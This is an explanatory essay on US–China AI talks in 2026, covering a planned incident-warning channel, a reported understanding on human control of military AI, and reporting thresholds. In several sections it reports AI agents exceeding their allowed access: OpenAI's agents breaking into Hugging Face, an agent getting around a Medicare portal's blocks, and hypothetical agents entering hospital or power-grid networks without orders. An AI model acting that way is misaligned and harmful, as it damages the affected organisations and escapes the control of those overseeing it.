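
### Does agreement need a disaster?

Some people expect governments to cooperate on AI only after it has killed many people. The response to the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 supports this view. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours about the radiation, and five months after the explosion governments adopted a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that affect other countries. The hotline's history offers some support too, since proposals from both sides produced no agreement before the Cuban crisis.

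But that crisis did not end in a nuclear war, and the bomb in North Carolina did not explode. The naval agreement followed collisions that could have been far worse. A near miss was enough to prompt action in these cases because it gave governments a specific problem to solve, and the remedy required little sacrifice.

Deaths do not always persuade rivals to act on a shared danger. Winkler, quoted by the Hampton Roads Naval Museum, writes that clashes in the air killed more than 100 American and Soviet aviators between 1945 and 1960, yet the two countries did not sign the Incidents at Sea Agreement until 1972. By then the political setting had changed, and both governments wanted results for a summit. The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme even after the fatal accident at Sverdlovsk, and by lying about the cause it kept the accident from becoming a shared warning.

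The near misses that led to agreements are the best known, so it is easy to overestimate how often near misses have that effect. Petrov's false alarm was among the most dangerous moments of the Cold War, but it led to no agreement because the other side did not know about it. If an AI system nearly caused a disaster in a secret military network, probably only the system's owner would learn from it.

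Waiting for a disaster would also work only if governments recognised its cause and were still willing to talk. If an AI system shut down a country's hospitals, the country's leaders might suspect a deliberate attack, and would then face the same problem as Washington and Moscow in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, with much less time to solve it.

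## Could the US–China agreements of 2026 work?

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create an incident channel through which either government would warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack. Two months later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military actions. Both governments have described the incident channel in writing, but outsiders know of the military understanding mainly from a television interview with Bessent.

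### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, the Chinese complained about American limits on technology, and they issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise was easy to make because neither country had announced a plan to give that decision to a machine, but it was clear and specific, and both governments published it.

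When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Trump visits Beijing | A decision to hold government talks |
| 23–25 September | Xi visits Washington | An AI dialogue and a promise of an incident channel |
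| 10 November | Bessent speaks in New York | He describes what the dialogue should cover |
| 16 November | The United States tightens its chip controls | China objects |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Trump speaks of guardrails, and Bessent of limits on military AI |
| Mid-December | The G20 meets in Miami | Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year |

In his November speech, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reports. He also expected an exchange of testing methods, which would require much more trust than a warning line.

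### What the two governments wrote

The White House posted its version of the September agreement late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its version the next day, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
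|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed to establish an AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | They agreed to establish one for SI incidents | They agreed to establish one for AI incidents |

The two texts are very close. In both, the governments have agreed to build the channel, but neither describes how it would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

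The difference in terms could matter. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the fact sheet, in which the White House claims that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A channel only for superintelligence in the usual sense would exclude the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The two governments probably both mean AI in general, but a duty officer deciding whether to call Beijing needs a written definition.

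Shared wording can also hide disagreement. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but Washington presented the summit as a set of deals and Beijing as a doctrine for the whole relationship. In May the White House said the relationship would rest on "fairness and reciprocity", and by September it had added "respect". The two governments' wording was still converging, but their aims may not have been.

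Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the presidents' own conversation may have been the promised exchange. If so, it could not have covered much. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an hour-long meeting, and the leaders also had to discuss trade, energy, Iran and Taiwan. Comparing ways of testing a model, for example, would take engineers several days.

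### What is known of Shenzhen

Bessent described the military understanding on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the summit. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026; AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

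These are three different rules.

| Case | Humans in any decision | No autonomy in major actions | A human launches major operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| An air-defence system automatically fires at one incoming missile | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A general orders a large drone attack, and software then picks every target | Forbidden | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| An officer approves each suggested target after about 20 seconds | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
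| A military AI agent shuts down a foreign power grid without orders | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The broadest version would require the United States to change its own policy, because the Pentagon's directive lets senior officials approve weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also announced a command for autonomous warfare seven weeks earlier. Bessent therefore probably meant something closer to the narrowest version, in which a person starts the operation and software may do much of the rest. That version would still rule out the worst case in the table, a machine that starts a war, but it would do little about a commander who approves whatever the software suggests.

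TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which actions are "major" and how much human participation is enough. They have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US broadcaster VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He thinks the Chinese army wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies, which a slow human check would hinder.

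The understanding also lacks a text. VOA did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control", but it does not mention armed forces, and neither do Trump's descriptions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" and had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The Epoch Times asked the White House about the agreement and got no reply before publication.

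Bessent travelled with Trump and is in charge of AI relations with China, so he is unlikely to have invented the agreement. Xi may well have said something about human control that Bessent took to cover weapons. But only the US has described the understanding, so there is very little to hold China to. If a Chinese drone fired on a Philippine ship without orders, China could say that it had never accepted Bessent's version, and that firing on one ship was not major anyway. The Lima statement of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but both countries published it, so each knew what the other had accepted.

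### How a warning would travel

Several things must happen before an incident channel can carry a warning. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. The company must notice what its agent has done and tell the US government, whose staff must work out what happened and who the victim is. If the event is serious enough to cross an agreed threshold, they warn their Chinese counterparts, who check the hospital's systems and respond. The warning will be late if any of the earlier steps is slow, even if the line between the capitals is fast.

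Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also need technical staff for the channel, perhaps at existing safety institutes. The United States has no federal law requiring AI developers to make such reports, and CAISSI, the body best suited to supply the staff, has no permanent leader. China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours since November 2025. But those rules mainly cover attacks on an operator's own network, and might not apply to a Chinese developer whose agent broke into someone else's.

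The two best-documented incidents of 2026 show where such a chain could fail. Neither had a Chinese victim, so the table presents hypothetical versions in which each did.

| Step | Hugging Face break-in | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notices | OpenAI missed signs from May and named its own models eight days after the attack ended | OpenAI recorded the breach after 54 days |
| It tells its government | No federal AI law required this | No federal AI law required this |
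| The government identifies the event | Easy, because the victim had already published a notice | Easy once OpenAI reported it |
| The event crosses the threshold | Yes if any break-in counts, doubtful if the rule requires serious harm | Yes if any break-in counts, no if the rule requires serious harm |
| The other side checks and responds | The victim had contained the attack before any warning could arrive | Staff confirmed the flaw 88 days after the breach |

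In the Hugging Face case, a warning would have come too late to help stop the attack. A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would have known for at least five days that an AI had attacked it, but not whose it was. It would have been more useful for Beijing to ask Washington whether the agent was American, and Washington could then have asked the few companies able to run such an attack. The channel should therefore carry enquiries from victims as well as warnings from the system's country of origin.

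In the Medicare case, the main obstacle is how long OpenAI took to notice. Neither a faster line of communication between governments nor a reporting duty can shorten that delay.

### Where to set the threshold

Experts already disagree about what should trigger a warning. Triolo suggests requiring one whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would have required a warning under Triolo's rule but not under the one Chan expects, since the Australian agency rated the impact "low".

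Triolo's rule would catch more early signs, but it would also produce a great many notices. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, though most of that activity may have been trivial. If the two governments exchanged 200 notices a year and two were serious, staff would read 99 harmless notices for every serious one. They might then leave a serious warning unread, as Australian officials at first did with OpenAI's email.

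Chan's rule limits use of the line, but harm is often unclear at the start. An agent that has read a few file names in a hospital network may shut the network down an hour later.

The governments could use both rules by having two levels of notice. Technical staff would regularly exchange lists of break-ins, and urgent calls would be reserved for events that could soon cause serious harm. Washington and Moscow eventually divided their messages in much the same way. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would add a channel for quickly alerting both leaders to an incident affecting nuclear command systems. She also distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A developer can report its own accident but may know nothing about a criminal who has downloaded its model.

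That last gap is especially wide for China, whose companies publish many open-weight models. OpenAI has records of what its model did when a customer misuses it, but a Chinese developer has none when someone in a third country runs its model on a rented computer. Beijing then has nothing to pass on, and Washington might think it is hiding something.

### False alarms, silence and cover

A government that receives a warning still has to decide whether to believe it. Someone could use the channel to disguise a deliberate attack by breaking into a network, waiting for the victim to notice, and then reporting the break-in as an accident.

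As an illustration, suppose a Chinese agency finds an American AI agent in its network and initially considers an accident and an attack equally likely. The agency should interpret a warning from Washington, or a week without one, according to how often Washington would report a real accident within a week and how often it would pass off an attack as an accident.

| Real accidents reported in time | Attacks passed off as accidents | Chance of an accident after a warning | Chance of an accident after silence |
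|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 10% | 20% | 33% | 53% |

In the top row, Washington is usually honest and quick, so a warning is reassuring. But silence looks like guilt, because an innocent government would probably have called. In the bottom row, Washington is just as honest but rarely learns of accidents in time, so its silence is almost no evidence either way.

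The danger arises if Beijing believes the top row but the bottom row is true. After a week of silence, it would put the chance of an attack at 80%, when the right figure is 47%. Without an incident channel, nobody would expect a call, so Beijing would not treat silence as evidence of an attack. A channel could therefore make misreading more likely if it commits Washington to more than American companies can deliver. The Medicare breach suggests that the bottom row is closer to the truth today. Each government should tell the other how slow its reporting is, which would be embarrassing but would reveal no military secrets.

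Warnings are harder to fake if they help the victim. A useful warning would give the network addresses the agent used, the flaw it exploited and the time the developer stopped it. A government that had attacked on purpose would not want to help the victim find and remove its agent, whereas one that had caused an accident would lose much less by sharing this information. A warning is even more convincing if it arrives before the victim has detected anything, because an undetected attacker would have no reason to speak up.

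False alarms also do harm. If a monitor in California wrongly reports that an agent has entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese engineers may disconnect equipment unnecessarily. A sender who fears causing this will want to wait until they are certain. Soviet and American officials faced the same choice between warning early and waiting when unexplained objects appeared on their radar. The sensible answer is for the sender to warn early, say that they are uncertain, and send a correction if the warning is wrong. The governments would have to agree in advance not to hold a mistaken warning against the sender.

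### What governments would rather keep secret

Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how it protects sensitive information. An American notice might disclose an unreleased model and its capabilities, and a Chinese reply might confirm that a particular network exists and is badly defended. Both governments would prefer to say less, but a vague notice from an honest government would look the same as one from a dishonest government.

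The temptation not to report an incident is greatest when it has uncovered something valuable. OpenAI's agent found a way around the Medicare portal's blocks, and OpenAI told Australia, an American ally. If an agent had found the same kind of flaw in a Chinese government system, American intelligence agencies might have preferred to keep it open and use it. Reporting the accident would mean giving up the flaw. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring only the time, the target and the developer's assurance that the agent has stopped, although such a short notice would be easier to fake.

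Military incidents would be the hardest to report. A navy that lost control of an AI agent in a Chinese network, for example, would have to admit that it had an agent there. The September texts do not exclude military incidents, but the examples that experts give are nearly all commercial.

### Older proposals for military AI

The incident channel is a confidence-building measure, which lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Paul Scharre argued for such measures in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They worried more about armed forces than about companies, and their concern covered AI that works as designed as well as AI that fails.

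Much of their concern is about the pressure to match an enemy's speed. Chinese writers describe a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans describe "hyperwar". Both terms refer to a stage at which combat moves too fast for people to control. A small mistake could then grow into a large battle before anyone had time to intervene.

Horowitz and Scharre also describe a danger in disputes short of war. A human captain understands an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but an autonomous boat follows its programming even if the situation has changed in a way its designers did not foresee. A commander who sends such boats into a crisis has in effect fixed some of his responses in advance. Drones have already been involved in escalating incidents in the East and South China Seas.

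Their proposals run from general talks to rules for particular weapons, and the agreements of 2024 and 2026 cover them unevenly.

| Proposal | Closest step by the United States and China |
|---|---|
| Talks between officials, soldiers and outside experts | The AI dialogue and several military working groups |
| Shared safety research and testing standards | Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods |
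| An agreement on incidents between autonomous vehicles, like the 1972 naval one | The armed forces are negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents |
| Markings that show when a vehicle is autonomous | None announced |
| Areas that autonomous weapons must not enter | None announced |
| Human control of nuclear launch | The Lima statement of 2024 |

The agreement on autonomous vehicles is probably the most promising of these for the two countries. Each navy could see how the other's drones behave, so neither would need to inspect software or depend on a company's report. The agreement could also supply the definition that the Shenzhen understanding lacks, for instance by forbidding an uncrewed vessel to fire first without a named officer's approval.

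The people who would negotiate an agreement are already meeting. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that a working group on unsafe encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Beijing disclosed the accident memorandum after Xi's September visit, but it was still unfinished by early December, partly because officials in Washington disagreed about it. Nothing published shows that the memorandum will cover AI.

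Horowitz and Scharre caution that governments in the late 19th and early 20th centuries correctly foresaw the danger of poison gas and aerial bombing, but often wrote rules that did not suit the weapons that emerged. Restraint also tended to collapse once war began. This is a reason to write rules about decisions, such as who may order a first shot, rather than about a type of software that may be obsolete in two years.

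### Why larger forums have achieved less

Many more countries have discussed military AI at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both supported a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed document. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, but neither the United States nor China did. None of these documents is binding, so the two countries' reluctance to sign suggests they might also resist a stricter text.

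Talks at the United Nations have aimed higher. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a convention on particularly harmful conventional weapons. In 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The talks work by consensus, so any one of the large military powers can block a treaty. The General Assembly needs only a majority, and well over 100 countries have voted there for resolutions calling for progress, but these resolutions cannot bind a state that wants such weapons.

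China's position in Geneva shows how much depends on definitions. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but then described them as weapons that nobody can switch off, that kill indiscriminately and that learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely restrict China. If Beijing interprets "human involvement" in a similarly permissive way, having an officer who can switch the system off would be enough to satisfy the Shenzhen understanding.

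Two governments can agree on definitions faster than 85 can, and most of the leading AI developers are in these two countries. A bilateral rule would leave out Russia, Israel, Turkey and other countries that build military drones, but it could still serve as a model for them, as the Soviet–American naval agreement did for later agreements. American and Chinese negotiators could also borrow draft language about human control from years of UN and REAIM talks.

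### The chip dispute

Three days before Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese use of advanced chips. The rules cover remote access, including computing power that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, and that Bessent's department helped to draft the new limits. Bessent is also the official responsible for building trust with China on AI.

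Sceptics can point to accusations of theft as well as to chips. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo in the spring accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. American officials who believe this will hesitate to explain in detail how they test a model, because a good test of a dangerous ability also shows what to aim for in training. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides unwilling to give anything away.

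Another problem is that Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, which is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. An administration that believes this will prepare to receive reports of Chinese accidents through the channel, and will put less effort into making American companies report their own.

China has a history of cutting off contact when it is angry. It cancelled several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The United States sees a hotline as most valuable in a crisis, whereas China has often treated contact as something the other side must earn by behaving well. If Beijing treated the incident channel that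 way, it would be unavailable when both countries needed it most.

Chip controls also affect what either side could verify later. Some proposals for checking AI agreements rely on security features inside chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it may buy under licence, while it tried to build its own supply. If China succeeds, security features in American chips could monitor less of its computing power.

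### What limited talks can still do

Supporters can accept all of this because they expect less from the talks. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that one side could mistake an incident caused by AI for intentional escalation, since the two governments already distrust each other deeply. That danger exists however the chip dispute ends, and it may grow as the dispute gets worse. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that both governments still see practical value in talking about AI, although neither has eased the competition.

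The events of November give them some support. China did not cancel the Shenzhen summit over the chip rules, and the maritime working group began its meeting in Shanghai two days after the rules came out. China had called off those maritime talks, among others, in 2022. But Xi had reasons to keep Trump friendly in November that may not last, including the trade truce that expires in January, so one month is weak evidence of how the channel would work in a crisis over Taiwan.

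An incident channel could also provide evidence of a rival's honesty that speeches cannot. Suppose an honest rival would report 80% of its accidents and a dishonest one 40%, and a government starts out 40% sure that its rival is honest. If it independently discovers three accidents and finds that the rival reported all of them, it can be 84% sure. This would be evidence only of honesty about accidents. A country can report every accident and still race as fast as it can, and Bessent said in the same interview that America "must stay ahead".

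Sam Bresnick, who studied the Chinese army's doubts about AI, calls a conversation about risk the "low-hanging fruit" for the two countries. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought that even a modest agreement could support later ones. Liao would begin with scenarios, because analysts still lack concrete accounts of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officials could work through a few together without revealing any model or weapon. One scenario could start with an AI agent of unknown origin inside a hospital network and end when both sides have agreed who would have called whom, on what day and with what information. They could do this before either country passed a law, and it would quickly show whether anyone is staffing the promised channel.
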